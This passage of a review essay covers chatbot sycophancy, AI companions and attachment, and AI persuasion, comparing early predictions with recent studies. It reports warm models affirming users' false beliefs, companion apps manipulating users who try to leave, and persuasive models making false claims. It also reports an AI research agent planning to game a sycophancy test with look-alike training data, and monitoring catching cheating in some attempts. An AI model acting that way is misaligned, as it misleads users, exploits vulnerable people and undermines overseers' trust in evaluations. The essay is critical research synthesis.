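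The warmer models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 4.9 on general knowledge, and 7.4 on average. When the researchers added a remark that the user was sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Other feelings, such as anger and happiness, made no clear difference.

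Warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a user's false belief. In the researchers' example, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. When users stated a false belief and also expressed an emotion, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher when users did neither.

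Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether retraining alone had damaged the models. They trained three of them on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models performed about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on the knowledge test. A company that relied on such tests might not notice the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

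The cause may be the human writing that models learn from, in which people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind. The results suggest that a chatbot trained to comfort people may give worse advice to those who most need sound advice, but they do not prove that every friendly chatbot must be less accurate. Commercial developers use more elaborate training than this experiment did, and it is unclear how often users express sadness when asking a factual question.

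### The models of 2026

Many of the experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and newer models do much better on the simpler tests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models scored zero on 22 of 24 measurements of basic sycophancy, such as retracting an answer when the user objects. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), the 17 models tested reversed their stance on anywhere from 5.3 per cent of topics (Gemini 3 Flash) to 55.7 per cent (the much smaller Mistral-7B), and more capable models were generally less sycophantic.

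Progress has not been steady, though. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 to 1.83 between versions 2.0 and 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in version 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models.

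A single score can also be misleading. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models on 240 short moral scenarios. After the model judged whether someone's action was wrong, a simulated user either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without offering another. Models sometimes change their answers when asked twice, so the researchers also repeated each conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the changes that happened anyway.

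The models' ranking by sensitivity to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking by sensitivity to a mild challenge. A stated opinion increased GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge increased it by only 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the challenge, which increased its rate by 22 points, compared with 13 for the opinion. Claude Opus 5 did not change its judgements under either. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the effects were nearly 40 points larger on scenarios where a model was initially undecided.

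A chatbot's average sycophancy over many easy questions will probably understate how far it may shift towards the view of someone who asks about a difficult personal decision.

### Reducing sycophancy and what it costs

One approach is to change how a model reasons before it replies. *Narration-of-Thought* tested instructions that give the model a set structure for thinking through an ethical question. In test cases where the user was in the wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing half the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and never with the structured instructions. The result is promising, but a sample of ten prompts is too small for a reliable estimate.

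Training can make a more lasting change. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, trying each one on a small model and reading one another's results. Sycophancy, which the team described as "caving to a user's stated belief", was one of ten problems the agents worked on. Nearly all the methods for it trained the small model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself.

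The best method reduced sycophancy on the tests whose scores the agents were trying to improve and on another they had never seen. It also worked on a larger model. On the seven problems for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs after seeing results. In two runs on sycophancy that the team used for comparison, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

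Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The published methods therefore largely preserved those abilities, though small losses could have gone unnoticed. The team warned that the methods might harm abilities it had not measured, and noted that fixing one problem can make another worse. When agents tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the team required them to address all ten problems together and reject methods that significantly worsened any of them.

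A model can also score well because it was trained on material that closely resembles the test. Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In one case, an agent planned to write training messages that resembled the sycophancy test and to defend them as a general example of user pressure. None of the methods the team reported came from a cheating attempt.

A model trained to resist users may also resist correct objections. Huang and Zhang tested models on arithmetic, where the right answer is known. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. A developer who penalised every change of answer would discourage justified corrections as well as unjustified reversals.

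Less sycophantic models may be less pleasant to use. Sun and Wang's participants felt more irritation and resistance when the chatbot kept presenting both sides than when it adopted their view. But some praised a chatbot that acknowledged their opinion and then offered a different one, so developers may be able to make chatbots agree less while keeping them friendly.

### What the 1997 experiment foresaw

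Fogg and Nass were right that people can respond well to praise from a machine even when they know the praise is empty. Their broader conclusion, that flattery from computers works much as it does from people, has held up less consistently. In later studies, praise did not reliably make participants like a computer, and in Sun and Wang's experiment it made agreement look insincere.

Fogg and Nass did not anticipate in their experiment that computers might flatter users without being designed to. They chose when their computer would compliment players, and other researchers of the time also treated flattery as a designer's decision. A tutorial at CHI 97, a 1997 conference on human-computer interaction, included the question "When should computers flatter a user?" Developers of language models now face sycophancy that they did not deliberately build into their products and find difficult to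 remove.

Fogg and Nass's 1997 study did not test the kind of flattery that now causes most concern. The computer in their game praised players' questions whatever they typed, while a chatbot can accept a user's account of a quarrel and argue for it. The participants also knew that the praise was groundless, whereas users of sycophantic chatbots often describe them as objective. Fogg and Nass identified a weakness in people that chatbots can exploit, but they did not predict that machines would flatter people unprompted, or that this would affect how people treat one another.

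## Companions and emotional attachment

Fogg and Nass's participants played only one game with the computer that flattered them. Other early writers asked what would happen when people interacted with a machine for months or years and grew attached to it. Some hoped these relationships would relieve loneliness. Others feared that people would neglect their friends and families, or that companies would use artificial friends to collect personal information.

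### Toys, robots and virtual friends

In 2000 Picard described the "virtual friend" as only "a future possibility". She wrote that it raised many other concerns but did not say what they were.

Klein had been more specific in his thesis two years earlier, beginning with children. Toys such as Furbies and Tamagotchis (virtual pets that "die" if neglected) were then very popular. Klein wondered whether toys that respond, unlike the dolls and blankets children have always loved, were teaching a generation to treat computers as confidants. He imagined that a toy able to soothe a crying child or keep loneliness away might discourage the child from turning to parents and other children, and so from learning how to get on with people.

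Klein asked similar questions about adults. He wondered what would happen to people's sense of self-control if they routinely relied on machines to manage their feelings. He also feared that people who heard sympathetic phrases from software all day might respond less to real sympathy. But he thought a machine that listened might also ease loneliness in a society where families had little time for one another, and that people might become better listeners by copying it. He pointed out that cats and dogs comfort their owners even though they probably do not understand what is wrong.

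Turkle made the most sustained case against artificial friends. Turkle (2007) called a computational object designed to engage its user in a relationship a "relational artifact", and counted ELIZA among the first. In the London Review of Books (2006), she asked whether bonds with machines that only seem to care might be good for people in the "feel good" sense but bad for them morally.

Sherry Turkle argued that people were ready for the company of robots even though nobody had built robots worthy of human company. She called this "the robotic moment". Live Science reported her finding that many people now fantasised about robot friends who would always listen and never get angry or disappoint them. She thought the fantasy showed that people feared one another and lacked time and community. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), she wrote that she had watched the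 hope for artificial companionship grow stronger over fifteen years of research.

Turkle warned that people might sidestep their friends and family in favour of machines. Cowie noted that friends and family could also use a machine to sidestep their own responsibilities. For example, a son who has given his mother a talking robot may feel less need to phone her.

Cowie also discussed the broader fear that artificial worlds might absorb people so completely that they would become unwilling or even unable to deal with the real world. He accepted that nobody could rule out or quantify this risk, and he wanted researchers to keep watching for it. But he thought they should also tell the public that there was "no obvious reason" to expect effects that were especially harmful or hard to control.

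### The hopeful case

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks led COMPANIONS, a project funded by the European Commission to build software that would learn about its owner over a long period. *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008) summarised a meeting on such software, which Wilks had organised in Oxford in October 2007. The project was developing two prototypes. The Health and Fitness Companion would track its owner's diet and exercise. The Senior Companion would talk with older people, gradually piece together their life stories, keep them company if they were lonely and help them in emergencies.

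Wilks described an elderly Japanese woman with a talking doll called Primo Puel. She kissed it while it talked and felt safe when she could hear it chattering in the next room. She said it eased her loneliness more than praying at her dead husband's shrine. Sparrow would probably have called this a delusion, but her comparison is hard to dismiss because she had tried both.

Wilks also had a practical purpose in mind. In *Arius in Cyberspace*, the philosopher Kieron O'Hara explains that a companion would learn enough about its owner to deal with complicated technology on the owner's behalf. The internet's constant changes put many people off, but the companion would be "a relatively stable entity" with which they could bond. At the Oxford meeting, O'Hara also worried that if a companion stored the memories it shared with its owner, the owner might come to depend on it to recall them.

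Wilks's case depended on the companion serving its owner's interests. A publicly funded prototype might well do that, but a company that sells companions has other interests, some of which a Canadian lawyer had already described.

### Bots that befriend customers

In *Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce* (2004), Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examined automated characters that companies used to talk to customers online. He argued that these programs could simulate familiarity and friendship, sometimes to mislead consumers, while secretly collecting information about them. Kerr thought this undermined the consent that privacy law requires, because people who think they are chatting with a friend do not see the conversation as a request for data. In a 2005 paper with Marcus Bornfreud, he explicitly linked the problem to affective computing, which some developers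 used to make such characters seem trustworthy.

Kerr's examples already existed. *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots* (Steeves and Kerr, 2005) describes ELLEgirlBuddy, a program that chatted with teenagers by instant message for the magazine *ELLEgirl*. It played a red-haired 16-year-old girl who lived in San Francisco with her parents and older brother, liked kickboxing and sometimes wrote about disliking her body. Its purpose was to send readers to the magazine's website. ActiveBuddy, the company behind it, hoped that such characters would become users' actual friends, so that users would take product recommendations from them as they would from any friend.

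Steeves and Kerr warned of a vicious circle. The programs logged what users told them and used the logs in later conversations. The more information a program had about someone, the better it could imitate a friend, and the more that person would then tell it. Steeves and Kerr also pointed out that the conversations were voluntary. ActiveBuddy presented this as an advantage over junk mail, but it also meant that users lowered their guard.

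Kerr's warning is unusually precise about who would do the harm (companies), how (through friendly conversation) and to whom (consumers, especially children). Companies were already doing some of this, so Kerr deserves credit mainly for seeing that it would matter more as the programs improved.

### Who talks to companions now

Picard's cautious forecast was correct. Well over a decade passed between her remark and Microsoft's 2014 launch in China of Xiaoice, a chatbot designed to be a friend. The American company Luka opened its companion app Replika to the public in 2017.

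Surveys differ widely on how common such friendships now are, and they asked different questions. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families about technology, asked teenagers about "AI companions", described as digital friends or characters they could text or talk to whenever they wanted. The Pew Research Center asked teenagers what they used chatbots for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked adults whether they had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year.

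| Survey | People asked | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | 72 per cent had tried an AI companion, and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | 64 per cent used chatbots, and 12 per cent had turned to one for emotional support or advice |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | About 2,000 British adults | 33 per cent had used AI for support or social contact, 8 per cent weekly and 4 per cent daily |

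The two American results are compatible because people can try a companion without relying on it. The teenagers in the Common Sense survey most often said they used companions for entertainment or out of curiosity. The British adults who used AI for emotional purposes mostly used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than apps sold as companions.

Usage records suggest that such conversations make up a small share of the total. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Harvard sorted a large sample of messages by subject and classed 1.9 per cent as relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so that share would still be more than 300 million messages a week.

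Many attachments also begin by accident. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT studied a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and found that members more often described falling into the relationship while using a chatbot for something else than looking for one. Picard, Turkle and Wilks had all pictured a product that people would acquire for company, and did not foresee that attachment might begin with a practical task such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

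### When users say goodbye

A companion app earns more if people stay longer, so the moment when a user tries to leave is a good time to look for manipulation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied that moment in six widely used apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. To make the conversations realistic but comparable, they had a GPT model play the user. After the companion had replied four times, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the answer. They collected 200 answers from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

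| Tactic | What the companion does |
|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss, such as a photograph or a secret |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that the user would have to answer before going |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye |
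| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm |

Five of the apps did this in about 37 per cent of their answers on average, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a well-being app, never did, so the behaviour is evidently not an unavoidable result of using a language model. The other apps behaved this way even after exchanging only a few messages with the simulated users, and the audit did not test how they treat someone after a year.

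De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. After the most effective tactic, people engaged up to 14 times as much as they did after a plain farewell. But the baseline was low, because someone who hears "Bye, take care" has little reason to write anything more. Most of the extra messages were probably short.

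The researchers found that people stayed out of curiosity in some cases and anger in others, not because they were enjoying themselves. Angry people prolonged the conversation by writing back to complain. Some participants felt manipulated but still answered politely, as Reeves and Nass would have predicted, so recognising the tactic did not stop it from working on them.

The tactics can also hurt the company. In a final experiment, people who received manipulative farewells were more likely to say that they would stop using the app and speak badly of it, and they thought the company was more likely to be sued. Needy and coercive messages provoked the strongest reaction. Hinting at an untold secret does less damage to the company's reputation, so a firm could use this research to keep such hints and drop the needy and coercive messages.

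These farewells fit the definition of emotional manipulation better than most of what chatbots do. The user has just said they want to leave, and the reply exploits their courtesy or curiosity to keep them talking. The harm in any single case is tiny, a few more minutes on a phone. It is more serious for people who already find it hard to stop, but the study did not examine them.

Some toys of the kind that worried Klein now behave the same way. In 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, tested toys with built-in chatbots and found that some acted dismayed when told that the child had to leave.

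### What companies learn from confidences

Kerr's prediction about personal data has also come true. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for a healthier internet, reviewed the privacy policies and security of 11 romantic chatbots and gave all of them a warning label. All but one might share or sell users' personal data, or did not say enough to rule it out. Meta now uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements, as it announced in 2025.

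The programs have also become far better at Steeves and Kerr's two tasks. ELLEgirlBuddy matched phrases and kept simple logs. A companion built on a language model can recall that a user's brother has stopped drinking and ask how he is getting on. A good friend would ask the same question, and being asked makes people say more.

Kerr's warning about data collection has held, but he was less right about the business model. Companion app companies earn much of their money from subscriptions, so they have a reason to keep users attached even if they never sell user data. These findings do not show whether companies use companions to mislead people about products, as ActiveBuddy hoped to use a friend's recommendation.

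### Whether companions relieve loneliness

De Freitas is also the lead author of the best-known evidence that companions do people good. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2025, he and three colleagues asked people how lonely they felt before and after various activities. Chatting with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In another study, participants talked to a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after the sessions. Feeling heard by the companion best explained the benefit.

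The longer studies are less encouraging. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two together in March 2025. In the first, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to versions of ChatGPT and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice, and some talked to a more expressive one. The researchers also asked one group to discuss something personal each day and another to discuss impersonal matters, and let the rest talk about anything.

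By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone used the chatbot, so it is impossible to say whether it caused either change. The randomly assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. People assigned to discuss personal subjects ended up a little lonelier than those free to choose their subject, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text at first, though the advantage shrank among heavy users.

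The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. The trial could not show that heavy use caused this, because the researchers assigned the voices and subjects but let people choose how long to spend. Loneliness may have led to heavy use instead, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot and more time to do it. Newspapers nevertheless often reported thePattern as a finding that ChatGPT makes people lonely.

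In the second study, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT used software to scan more than three million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional engagement, such as pet names or talk of loneliness, without anyone reading them. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most conversations contained no signs of emotional engagement, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs found. An average across all users would therefore describe the most attached users poorly.

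Yutong Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, looked for those people on Character.AI. They surveyed 1,131 users, some of whom also donated their chat histories. People with fewer friends were more likely to use the app for companionship, and people who used it this way reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively, confided a great deal and had little support from other people. Again, this cannot show whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first. It does suggest that the people Wilks most wanted to help are not getting much lasting benefit, since those who used a chatbot in place of friends still reported lower well-being.

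The short and long studies mostly measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt right after a pleasant conversation. The questionnaires in the four-week trial measured loneliness in life generally, which a conversation can relieve only if it has a lasting effect. De Freitas and colleagues also compared a companion with watching videos or doing nothing, while the trials compared one chatbot with another.

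Both results could be true of the same person, who feels better each evening after talking to a companion but is just as lonely at the end of the month. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is consistent with this, since people became more attached to the warmer chatbots without any measurable benefit to their emotional health. A lonely person might reasonably want the relief anyway. But it is not worth it if evenings with the companion replace evenings that might have led to a friendship, and four weeks is too short to tell whether that happens.

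There is less evidence about the older people for whom Wilks designed his Senior Companion. In 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging began giving ElliQ, a tabletop device that talks and starts conversations, to older people living alone. The office has reported that nearly all users felt less lonely. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the device's effect from the effects of the attention that came with it or the easing of the pandemic. Artificial companions have comforted lonely people for an hour at a time, but whether they can do so over longer periods is still untested.

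### When a companion changes

Surveys ask people how attached they are. Twice in recent years, companies have tested it by taking something away.

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. At about the same time, Luka stopped Replika characters from engaging in erotic role-play worldwide. Some users who had thought of their characters as partners or spouses for years said the characters had suddenly become cold, or seemed to have had a lobotomy. The moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide helplines. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before the change.

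De Freitas and colleagues analysed the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that the character they knew had been replaced by a different one with the same name, not just that a feature was missing. Those who felt this most strongly were the most likely to mourn and to think less of the new version. In related experiments, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products they owned.

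The second case involved ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not sold as a companion. On 7 August 2025 the company introduced GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users found warmer. Some protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology.

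Huiqian Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found two kinds of loss. Some people had built their work around the model and resented the disruption, as they might with any tool. Others had bonded with it as a unique companion. Much of the anger was about having had no choice. Counting every protester as emotionally attached would therefore exaggerate how common attachment was, and people who post in such campaigns are not typical users.

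OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. The group attached to the model may still have been large, because only subscribers could choose it by then and 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

Neither episode shows that the relationships had been bad for people. Grief is a normal response to losing something valuable, and Wilks could have taken the protests as proof that companions gave their owners something real. But the episodes do contradict his picture of the companion as the one stable thing in a changing technological world. Luka and OpenAI could each alter a companion overnight for legal or commercial reasons unrelated to the user. O'Hara's worry about shared memories also applies, since a user who has confided in a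 companion for years cannot take the friendship to another company.

Klein had asked who would have control once people depended on machines for their emotional well-being. He found it hard to imagine the machine gaining control if people used it voluntarily. In both cases, the users had freely chosen the relationship, and the company had control.

### Friends and family

Turkle warned that people would use machines to avoid one another, and some do. In the Common Sense survey, a third of teenagers who used companions had taken an important or serious matter to one instead of to a person, and about a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. But 80 per cent still spent more time with their friends than with AI companions. Using a machine for one awkward conversation does not mean giving up on people, and it may be sensible for a teenager whose parents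 would react badly.

The trials offer some support for a slower effect. Participants in the four-week study by Fang and colleagues were socialising less by the end, but the study had no comparison group, so the decline may have had other causes. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that sycophantic chatbots make human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying. This is close to Turkle's point about friends who never disappoint, since a friend who gets tired or disagrees may compare badly with a program that does neither. The finding also supports Klein's fear that people used to sympathy from machines would be less receptive to sympathy from other people.

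Turkle's warning has held to a modest extent. People do turn to chatbots instead of friends and family for some conversations, and there is now some reason to think that agreeable chatbots encourage this. She expected the machines to be robots, but her argument largely applies to chatbots too, because it was about people's readiness to accept machines as company. Her larger fear, of a general retreat from human relationships, is untested. Testing it would require following the same people for years and separating the effect of chatbots from that of the phones they run on.

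Klein was right that young people would confide in machines, though he was thinking of small children with toys, and those who do so now are mostly teenagers with chatbots. Only years of observation could show whether this stunts their ability to deal with people. His opposite hope, that it would improve this ability, has a little support. About two in five companion users in the Common Sense survey said they had used social skills practised with an AI, such as starting a conversation, in real life. But teenagers may be poor judges of where they learned such skills, and the survey did not collect their friends' views on whether they had improved.

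Cowie's reassurance is harder to judge because it covers both how harmful the effects of absorbing artificial worlds would be and how difficult they would be to control. Nothing yet shows that large numbers of people have lost the will to deal with the real world, so he may turn out to be right about the harm to the average user. Averages do not reflect the small group of heavy users, however, and the families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine allege that dependence on a chatbot contributed to their deaths. Control has proved awkward in a way he did not discuss, because switching off an absorbing character, which a company can do at any time, hurts the people most attached to it.

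Cowie's reassurance was mistaken even given what there was reason to expect at the time. He was considering what the technology might do to people by accident. But companies that profit from long conversations have a reason to make companions hard to leave, and Steeves and Kerr had already described a firm that wanted its software to become teenagers' friends.

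## Persuasion through emotion

The company behind ELLEgirlBuddy hoped that teenagers would take a program's advice because they thought of it as a friend. Cowie feared a more extreme kind of persuasion. He wrote that if engineers gave a machine with "flawless logic, endless patience, and no conscience" the ability to manipulate emotion, the result could be "an almost irresistible persuader". His example was a system that talked people into buying a financial service that was wrong for them.

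The warning combines three claims: that machines can persuade people, that they do it by influencing people's feelings, and that people can hardly resist. Researchers have since tested all three on tens of thousands of people, though almost always in one short conversation per person.

### How a machine would choose its appeals

Cowie cited a 2005 paper by Marco Guerini and Oliviero Stock, computer scientists in Trento, Italy. They wanted to build persuasive machines, and the paper was about how to do so ethically. Stock, Guerini and Pianesi later described it, in *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems*, as a model in which the program reasons about ethics while it plans what to say. Emotion was only one of its tools. Guerini, Stock and Zancanaro named the others in *Toward Intelligent persuasive Interfaces* as argument and social power (threats and promises).

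Guerini, Stock and colleagues (2011), in *Approaches to Verbal Persuasion in Intelligent User Interfaces*, explained how a program might choose an emotional appeal. It would consider what the listener currently feels, which emotion it should display to be most persuasive, and what its message might make the listener feel, since an unwanted feeling could get in the way later. They left open whether the program should also have emotions of its own. One view is that a perfect persuader should be "emotion neutral" and display whatever emotion works, which comes close to Cowie's machine without a conscience. The other is that having emotions would help the program cope with surprises.

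In a conversation, the program would propose something and give reasons, then classify the listener's reaction, for example as an objection or a refusal. It would infer from this what the listener believed and wanted, and then defend, change or drop the proposal. Guerini and colleagues also cited research suggesting that people in a good mood examine information less systematically. A program that could detect moods might therefore use its weakest arguments when the listener was in a good mood.

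People seem to find emotional persuasion especially objectionable. Stock and colleagues asked 124 Italian students about emergencies in which a voice urges someone to sacrifice one person to save others from a runaway trolley. On average, 57 per cent found it morally acceptable for the voice to use plain argument, and 55 per cent accepted a lie. Only 37 per cent accepted an appeal to positive emotions and 24 per cent an appeal to negative ones. It made no difference whether the voice belonged to a stationmaster or a computer. The ranking of the strategies was similar in a second study of 237 Americans. However, these emergencies are a poor guide to how people judge persuasion in advertising.

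### Returning a computer's favour

The early evidence that a machine could get people to do things came from reciprocity, a simpler social mechanism than emotion. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return favours to a computer as they do to one another. Each of their 76 participants first used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half received very useful information and the rest received mediocre results.

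The participants then had a chance to help a computer by comparing colours on its screen, supposedly so that it could create a palette to match human vision. They could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half worked on the computer they had already used, and the others moved to an identical one. The table shows the averages for people who had received useful information.

| What the researchers measured | Same computer | Different computer |
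|---|---|---|
| Comparisons completed | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Seconds spent | 104.4 | 60.3 |
| Comparisons correct | 4.47 | 3.19 |

Both groups had received equally good help, so the most likely explanation is that people felt they owed something to the specific computer that had helped them. They also reported feeling happier. Fogg and Nass took the higher number of correct comparisons as a sign of better work, but people who attempt almost twice as many will usually get more right. People who had received mediocre information made more mistakes when they worked for the same computer than when they moved to another one, which suggests retaliation.

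The favour took participants less than two minutes on average, and nobody had to change an opinion. But the computer gave them no argument for doing more work, so it influenced them through a social feeling. Fogg and Nass suggested that a system might not need to do anything extra for its users, because designers could present its ordinary work in a way that makes people want to reciprocate. They left it to later research to determine when this would be ethical. Chatbots routinely help people, but the large experiments on AI persuasion have mostly used chatbots that had not helped the participants beforehand.

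### Changing people's opinions

The largest of these experiments compared the methods that people had expected to make AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. They instructed the models to persuade participants of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

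| What the researchers compared | Difference in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently | 3.5 |
| Open models with and without a second model choosing their most persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, or just to be as persuasive as possible | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
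| Replies with and without personalisation | 0.4 |

Telling the model to use facts shifted opinions by 10.6 points, the most of the eight strategies tested. Some strategies that rely more on feelings and values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and asks about personal experiences.

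Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The claims did not have to be true. Overall, 81 per cent were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use facts. But telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of producing so many claims.

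An earlier study had shown that argument could shift even beliefs thought to resist evidence. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average but changed little among people who discussed something unrelated, and the effect lasted at least two months. The persuasion was personal in that the model replied to each person's own reasons, but it addressed their evidence rather than their loneliness or fear.

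Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a bigger role for personal details. In their study, 900 Americans each had a short online debate with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher than in debates against a person who lacked it. When GPT-4 also lacked the information, its advantage was not statistically significant.

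The 81 per cent figure conflicts less than it seems to with the small effect of personalisation in the British experiments. It comes from comparing a well-informed machine with an uninformed human, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised and unpersonalised versions of the same models. Their sample was also more than eighty times as large. Neither study gave the model information about the listener's current mood, so neither tested the kind of adaptation Guerini and Stock had in mind.

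### Against expert persuaders

Later experiments tested AI against people more skilled at persuasion than online volunteers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for cash prizes. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. None of the 318 estimates of an individual human's persuasiveness was statistically significantly higher than the AI average.

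To find out why, the researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

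Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were both fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7. Rapport may therefore have contributed something, but the lost information seems to have mattered more. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

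Cowie assumed that machines would be able to persuade people, and they can. But his list of their strengths left out the one that seems to matter most, how quickly they can produce relevant information. Their logic is also not flawless, since many of their claims are wrong.

This kind of persuasion can still bypass people's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly participants felt it had lied or made things up. Someone who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot check most of them. This may be manipulation in the ordinary sense, although it does not work mainly through emotion.

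### Getting people to act

Facts are less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as pig farming and facial recognition. In the second experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

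That experiment compared eight strategies, including one that used vivid images and accounts of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage. All eight worked. Giving people facts about the issue was the least effective, at 16.2 points, and letting the model combine all the methods was the most effective, at 23.7. The emotional strategy therefore did at least as well as the facts, but slightly less well than getting people to plan exactly when and how they would sign (21.2 points) or leading them through a series of growing commitments (20.6 points).

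The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models were mostly prompting sympathisers to do something that takes very little effort, much as a volunteer collecting signatures does.

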